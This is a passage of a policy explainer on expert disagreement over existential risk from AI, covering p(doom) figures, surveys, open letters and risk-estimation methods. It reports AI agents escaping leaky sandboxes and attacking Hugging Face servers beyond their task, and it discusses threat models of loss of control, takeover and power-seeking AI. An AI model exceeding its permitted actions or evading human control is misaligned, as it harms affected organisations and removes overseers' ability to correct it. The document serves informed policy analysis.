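# Why scientists do not agree on existential risk from AI, and how policymakers can weigh conflicting experts

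## What the experts disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's future prospects, including people's control over their own future. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). AI researchers now put the chance of an existential catastrophe anywhere from near zero to near certainty, and there is no accepted method for deciding between their estimates. An official who has to act on their advice will hear confident, incompatible answers from qualified people who are often answering different questions.

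### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous quantities of text. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He expected it soon, in systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior figures voice fears in private that they soften for the press. Coxon has first-hand knowledge of what insiders believe, but he offered little evidence that they are right beyond the pace of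 recent progress.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), answered the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that he said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He did not explain how he reached the number. Veiga's overview for the Associated Press credits Coxon, rather than Hubinger, with a 10% estimate, but Coxon's seven posts contain no percentage.

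Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, joined OpenAI's board that same week. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes his statement that there is "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Christiano did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as saying that "most people could die" as a result, which he presents as a possibility rather than an expectation.

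On 10 September, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI. He told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and that fears of data centres and of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought that the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). In these remarks, Michael discussed public fears and how to reduce the harms, but did not address whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence.

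### What the numbers refer to

P(doom) is insiders' informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often quote one without a definition or a date, and "doom", as Axios notes, covers both criminals or states using AI as a weapon and AI systems slipping beyond human control. The table gives some of the best-known figures, with the outcome and period each refers to. Besides the reports above, it draws on *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), which covers a lecture Christiano gave in November. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.

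| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Stanciuc |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | next 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Hinton (April 2024) | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | no date | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Amodei (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
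| Christiano | perhaps 20% | AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | within a year | Wilkins |
| Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | if developers go as fast as they can | Wilkins |

Nobody can rank these people by pessimism from these figures, because the figures cover different outcomes and periods. Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, so Hubinger's estimate of the wider risk must be at least as high as his number for extinction. Hinton's two numbers may be consistent, since the lower covers extinction within 20 years and the higher covers a vaguer outcome with no end date. Christiano's 20% includes collateral damage, some of which would be a catastrophe in the narrower sense of a very large harm short of extinction. Each study sets its own threshold for a catastrophe, in deaths or in money. One of Amodei's fears is that a swarm of AI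 agents takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which might meet such a threshold without being an existential catastrophe.

The wider definition has its critics. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took his title from a phrase of the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks and asked what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual candidate is a world in which people survive but have permanently lost the power to decide anything important. Benthall also sets out a standard way of breaking down a risk:

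R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. If E is every human life from now until the sun burns out, R is enormous even when H and V are small. "Existential risk" here means only the chance of the outcome. Two people can agree on that chance but disagree about how much weight to give the size of the loss.

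The figures also do not amount to a scientific consensus, meaning broad agreement among the relevant researchers that exists because the evidence supports it. Veiga found no agreement on likelihood and no widely accepted estimate of timing, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as "unusually ambiguous". Some existing agreements could be mistaken for a consensus. More than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but a person could sign it with a p(doom) of 1% or of 60%. According to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026), Marks wrote that more senior AI developers are generally more worried. Evidence might explain that pattern, but so might recruitment. Amodei says in *We Must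 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices.

### The main camps

The most alarmed group expects superintelligence to escape human control whoever builds it. Its best-known members work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who contributed to *The Problem*. They argue that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely behave as though it had goals, that present methods would very likely give it the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. They conclude that extinction is "the expected outcome" of building one with anything like current understanding. To support the first claim, they cite cases such as the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating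 the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. These cases are not evidence for the claims about goals, which are just as necessary to the argument.

Christiano has the same fear but is less certain. His estimate of about 50% assumes that AI is developed at full speed, so he thinks the odds depend a good deal on how people proceed.

A middle group thinks the risk is real but modest. Many of its members are anonymous survey respondents who put the chance of extinction at a few percent or less. Amodei is the closest the group has to a prominent spokesman, but he fits awkwardly because his 25% estimate is not modest. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks careful developers and governments could make the risks "very small" with the right choices, though this is no guarantee that they will.

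The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed societies. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, because the recent incidents of AI systems going rogue came from bad design and poor oversight and were "totally preventable".

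Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, accepts more of the alarmed case than LeCun does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day and that the companies are guilty of hubris. But he argues that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last human. He says he has never seen the alarmed camp address this with any sophistication. In Benthall's formula, LeCun disputes H and Marcus disputes V. Marcus's objection is much stronger against extinction than against a permanent loss of control, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive.

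### Four questions under one number

The quarrel runs together four questions. Will anyone build such AI, and when? Would it be dangerous? Would society stop it in time? What should be done? A p(doom) multiplies the answers to the three factual ones:

p(doom) = P(built) × P(dangerous, if built) × P(not stopped, if built and dangerous)

The camps disagree less about whether and when AI will surpass humans than their heated debate suggests. *The Problem* says AI more capable than any human is possibly a year or two away and probably less than two decades away. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Marcus disputes when such AI will arrive more than whether it will.

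The danger is harder to settle. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of the startup Hugging Face. LeCun says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. LeCun may well be right that better engineering would have contained these agents. But a leaky sandbox explains only how they got out, not why they attacked Hugging Face. If Amodei's account of the targets is correct, the agents did more than they were asked to do.

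Whether society would step in is a question about institutions, and computer scientists have no special authority on it. Michael trusts markets and cooperation. Coxon calls himself optimistic about coordination and thinks incidents like the Hugging Face attack have made agreements between American companies more feasible. But he does not believe the world is on track to prevent a global race. Christiano told his November audience that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

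None of this determines what to do, as an invented example shows. Anna thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to arrive, 30% likely to be dangerous if it does, and 40% likely to go unstopped if it is dangerous. Ben's estimates are 30%, 90% and 40%, so each has a p(doom) of 10.8%. A permanent ban that was certain to work would remove that risk for both. But by Anna's estimates it would also give up a 63% chance of a safe superintelligence, with whatever cures and wealth that might bring, compared with a 3% chance by Ben's. They could therefore vote on opposite sides even if they agreed on how much human life and progress are worth.

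Coxon and Amodei come close to the same pattern, though people in real disputes rarely state their numbers so neatly. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the personal blog *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wants companies to slow down enough for safety work and outside evaluators to keep up. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

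In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, attributed part of the disagreement to how much time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

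Experts also disagree about who should make decisions about AI development, a dispute that has little to do with probability. Amodei's plan would involve governments, but Anthropic has meanwhile been choosing its own first steps, and Dave Karpf objects to leaving that choice to the company. He welcomes the admission that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Coxon, who describes the technology in far more frightening terms than most critics of the industry would accept, objects on similar grounds, arguing that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

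## Reading the surveys of expert opinion

The people quoted so far are all prominent, some of them because they hold strong views. Surveys also reach researchers who never give interviews, and since 2023 several groups have asked hundreds or thousands of them about AI. The headline figures still range from 2% to 25%, and one of the most quoted, 3%, is not a probability. Much of the spread comes from whom the organisers asked and how they phrased the question, but some of it is real disagreement.

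### What each survey asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey of a standing panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute surveyed the panel along with superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects) and members of the public. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, based on the population at the start of that period. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths.

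The Institute asked for separate estimates under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a good assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can equal or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work, and the medians rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the median for 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

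Neither 2% nor 10% is the experts' overall estimate of the risk. To get one, a reader has to supply the chance of each scenario. Someone who accepted both figures, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything in between would arrive at 6%:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and force protective rules before the deaths reached 10% of humanity. The Institute's summary gives no panel size, recruitment method or response rate for the wave, and an official should ask for all three before relying on the numbers.

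Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They recruited participants by emailing people from a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public form where people could volunteer, and using professional networks. They could track responses only to the emails and colleague nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The participants were risk specialists rather than AI researchers in general. The project's own summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from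 Artificial Intelligence*, lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, government policymakers and risk managers from financial firms among them.

The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and participants rated only the ones they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave a catastrophic outcome an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for concentration of power. With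 "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures, the two highest probabilities fell to 12%, the probability for AI misalignment fell by eight points to 9%, and none fell below 5%.

It is tempting to add these figures up. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask for the joint probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the overlap were complete, the panel's answers would be consistent with a total no higher than 21.5%.

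A much smaller poll produced the highest median. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so as worded it also covered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that might end human control of the future. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

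*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reached a far wider group and did not ask for a probability. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had written AI papers posted on the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and offered no payment. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. The reported response rate, 7.6%, matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited.

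The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, the source of the widely quoted 3%. But the team used separate labels for the related worries of alignment and control (4.0% of respondents), advanced AI (2.0%), safety in general (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could carry up to three labels, so these groups overlap. A researcher who combined all five could have reported up to 12% from the same answers.

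In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. It offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. It put three versions of its main question to different random groups, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years", and 10% when it specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The means were much higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

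| Survey and date of answers | Who answered | Response rate | Outcome | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | standing panel of AI experts | not given | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leading figures in existential-risk work | not given | extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | by 2100 | median 25% |
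| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | 20% where tracked | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, for each risk separately | five years | mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4.3% analysed | none; greatest worry about AI | none | 3.4% named existential risk |
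| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | 15% | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | none, or 100 years | median 5%, or 10% in one wording |

All five predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the public quarrel that followed in September.

### Why the results are so far apart

The summit attendees and the AI Impacts respondents answered questions about nearly the same outcome, yet one median is five times the other. Some of that gap may exist because the surveys were two years apart, or because the summit question also covered causes other than AI. Most of it probably comes from who was surveyed. People who think existential risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it, but those who have spent years on a problem may also have learned something about it, and the two explanations are hard to separate. In the AI Impacts survey,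 respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, against 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues concede, about a similar comparison, that worry may just as easily be the cause of thinking about the subject as the result. Saeri and colleagues see the same difficulty in their own panel, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned, and each expert rated only the risks in their own specialism.

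The threshold for what counts as a disaster matters even more. The Institute's panel shows this most clearly, because the same experts answered about two sizes of disaster. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, they gave 1% or 5%, depending on the scenario. Superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, and the public, the least alarmed of the three groups on this question, gave it 35%.

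The threshold also explains much of the apparent disagreement between the expert panel and the Delphi study. The expert panel's median member gave a one-in-four chance that such a smaller event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. That implies a probability of roughly 16% (0.62 × 0.25), not far from the Delphi panel's 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030. The Delphi panel is still more pessimistic, since it was considering one kind of risk at a time and a far higher death toll. But both questions counted $100 billion of damage as enough, and a severe cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks on their list already cause more damage than that every year. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about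 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

None of these thresholds matches existential risk. People could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and the Institute's question would miss a permanent loss of control in which few people died. The Institute's 10% figure could therefore be higher or lower than the experts' estimate of existential risk. Small details of a definition can also decide whether an event counts. The same experts gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey wave closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them.

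A longer horizon should raise the estimated risk, as it did in the expert panel, where the rapid-progress estimate for 2100 was ten times the one for 2030. In the AI Impacts survey, however, the median was 5% both with a 100-year limit and with no limit. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may have chosen a round number and paid little attention to the time limit.

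The 10% median for loss of control is odder. Failing to control advanced AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. The most likely explanation is that the longer wording brought a specific story to mind, which felt more probable than an abstract one. The way a question was asked made a bigger difference elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents who were asked to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task gave a date 17 years away. Those who were instead asked to estimate the chance of this by certain fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away.

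The choice of average also distorts comparisons between surveys. The AI Impacts headline figure of 5% is a median, while the mean for the same question was 16.2%. The Delphi figures are means, so comparing the Delphi panel's 21.5% with the AI Impacts 5% mixes different kinds of average, as well as different outcomes, populations and time horizons.

Even after allowing for all that, respondents within each survey still disagree widely, although they read the same wording. The summit attendees belong to a small community with shared assumptions, yet their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of them understood disempowerment differently, but this probably explains only part of the range.

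### Worrying most about something else

The London survey's 3% is the share of respondents who put existential risk first among their worries about AI, while the AI Impacts 5% is the median probability that respondents gave to AI destroying or disempowering humanity. Both figures can be correct, although commentators often contrast them as if one must be wrong. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity, and three of them name this as their greatest worry. The other 97 name misinformation, job losses or surveillance, which they regard as nearly certain or already under way. For this group, a survey like London's would report 3% and one like AI Impacts' would report a median of 5%.

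The 97 researchers' answers are still puzzling. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. These researchers therefore either rank their worries some other way, have something milder than extinction in mind, or do not fully believe their own 5% estimate. No survey here asked the same people both questions, so nobody can say which.

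The AI Impacts data show that the same person can be optimistic about AI and substantially afraid of it. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Elsewhere in the survey, 86% said that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

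The London team claims more than its survey question can support. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The survey suggests that few researchers put the threat first, but they could still be concerned about it. The paper also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team did not define the term, so the 51% may mean less than it appears to, but it is still hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

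The 3% figure is useful because it shows that existential risk was not the main concern of most AI researchers in mid-2024. An official who had listened only to the loudest voices on either side would not have guessed this. In the Responsible AI UK article, the team values the answers as a record of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

### Did AI Impacts frame its survey to produce alarm?

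Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences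 on AI ethics.

Critics also object to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues have the more basic objection that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

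Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers most of these criticisms in detail in *FAQ*, a defence of the method. She explains that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks. Extinction came up on the third page or later, and half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of it. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the extinction question, the median estimate would still be 5%. Grace spent much of the survey's funding on paying respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

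Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. This nearly rules out the idea that the headline figure came from a group of people who were already very worried about AI.

Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to only part of the survey. The question on the long-run effects of AI told respondents to assume that superior machines would exist, and the median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. The three extinction questions did not include this instruction, and their median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%.

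Non-response bias is harder to rule out. Since 85% of those contacted did not take part, the survey by itself shows only that about 7% or 8% of the people AI Impacts wrote to gave a risk figure of 5% or more. Applying the results more widely assumes that non-respondents think much as respondents do. Grace checked this where she could. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the pool. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher risk figures, so their absence would make the survey understate the risk. She admits that some researchers refuse because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked a few non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, two of the 12 who replied wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, but 12 people are too few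 to support a conclusion. Her stronger point is that the London survey, which critics have used against hers, had a much lower response rate and reports no comparable effort to measure the bias.

The answers of people who had hardly considered the subject rule out one kind of bias in the survey, but they also suggest that for many respondents 5% was a first reaction rather than the result of analysis. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk assessment, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally have typed 0 or 1 than 5, and that a great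 many respondents gave 10% or more. This is a fair answer for AI researchers, who are used to probabilities. But she regards the forecasts as rough estimates, better used as a reason to investigate the danger than as numbers to act on directly.

The survey shows that in 2023 many ordinary AI researchers, most with no professional stake in existential risk, would not call the danger negligible when asked. But it is poor evidence that the danger is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%. The London survey lets each person name only "one thing", so respondents cannot record a serious second worry.

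### Open letters

Officials are at least as likely to encounter expert opinion in an open letter as in a survey. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI research, once automated, will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

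The letter contains no probability, date or definition of disaster. Its signatories asked for the means to slow down, which a person could want without thinking that anybody should use them yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped to attract signatures. Comments attached by some signatories show how much room the wording left for different views. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination as automated research speeds up progress. Laura Weidinger reasoned that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it with care. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison, so a reader could endorse Weidinger's comment and still reject the whole idea of superintelligence.

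A letter also doesn't show what share of the people who considered it signed. Nobody outside the campaign knows how many employees saw the text and refused, or whether they refused because they disagreed, disliked the wording or feared for their jobs. The 1,171 signatories could be a large majority or a small minority. Collecting another thousand names would not help, because the organisers were looking for supporters, not a representative sample.

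Letters have an advantage over anonymous surveys because signatories publicly put their names to a position. The signatories of this letter work for companies that any slowdown would affect, and they know things about the technology that outsiders do not. The letter is good evidence that concern about losing control extends well beyond a few dissidents and includes leaders of several companies. Finding out what share of frontier developers hold this view, and how strongly, would require surveying a random sample of them, including people who never signed a letter.

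### A checklist for any figure

- Is the number a probability, or a share of people who hold some opinion?
- Who answered, and out of how many invited? Count completed responses, not surveys started. For a letter, there is usually no answer.
- When did people answer? Publication can come nearly two years later.
- What exactly would have to happen? Look for the number of deaths, any financial threshold that could be met without deaths, and whether disempowerment counts.
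- Does the question cover AI alone or every cause?
- By what date?
- What were respondents told to assume? If the figure depends on a scenario, how likely is the scenario?
- Is it a median or a mean?
- Did the organisers try other wordings, and how far did the answers move?

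## Checking how a risk estimate was made

The surveys collected thousands of numbers but hardly any of the reasoning behind them. Officials need that reasoning before relying on an estimate, because they can't tell from the number alone how carefully it was made. People estimate existential risk in four ways: they count how often similar things have happened, multiply the chances of the steps that would lead to disaster, ask someone with good judgement for a number, or test existing AI systems and argue from the results. A published estimate often depends on more than one of these methods.

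### Counting past cases

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers form a reference class, the set of past cases an analyst uses to estimate how often something new will happen. The method requires many past cases, and the new case must come about in much the same way, but the result is a figure that outsiders can check. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that the choice of data might change a car insurer's estimate by 20%, a small enough difference for setting premiums.

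With a good physical theory, the method can even work for events that nobody has seen. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and because they can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, they can infer how often a far larger impact would occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. But the physics covers only the asteroid, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has comparable data on whether people would manage to deflect it.

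Human behaviour is much harder to extrapolate. In a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, the death tolls followed a power law: each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack rarer by about the same factor. If that line continues all the way to the entire human population, the chance that terrorists wipe out humanity in the next 50 years is 3 in a billion. The blogger did this sum to show why nobody should believe the answer. The recorded attacks span about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in deaths, and the extrapolation adds another seven. The study also found that the exponent, which sets how steeply the line falls, had varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of

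10^(7 × 1.5) ≈ 30 billion

For existential risk from AI, there is not even a short trend to extrapolate. Analysts have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor persuasively object that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would give a tiny risk, but only for past systems. Anyone who gives an official an estimate based on a reference class should also report what other plausible reference classes would have given.

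### Multiplying the steps

An analyst who has no past cases to learn from can split the disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's (2021) report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report is about AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could do with power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and hacking. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system might seek it even if its makers never intended that.

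Carlsmith set out six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The table shows his probabilities beside two invented sets, one giving a higher risk than his and one a lower risk.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 60% |
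| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |

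With his numbers, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

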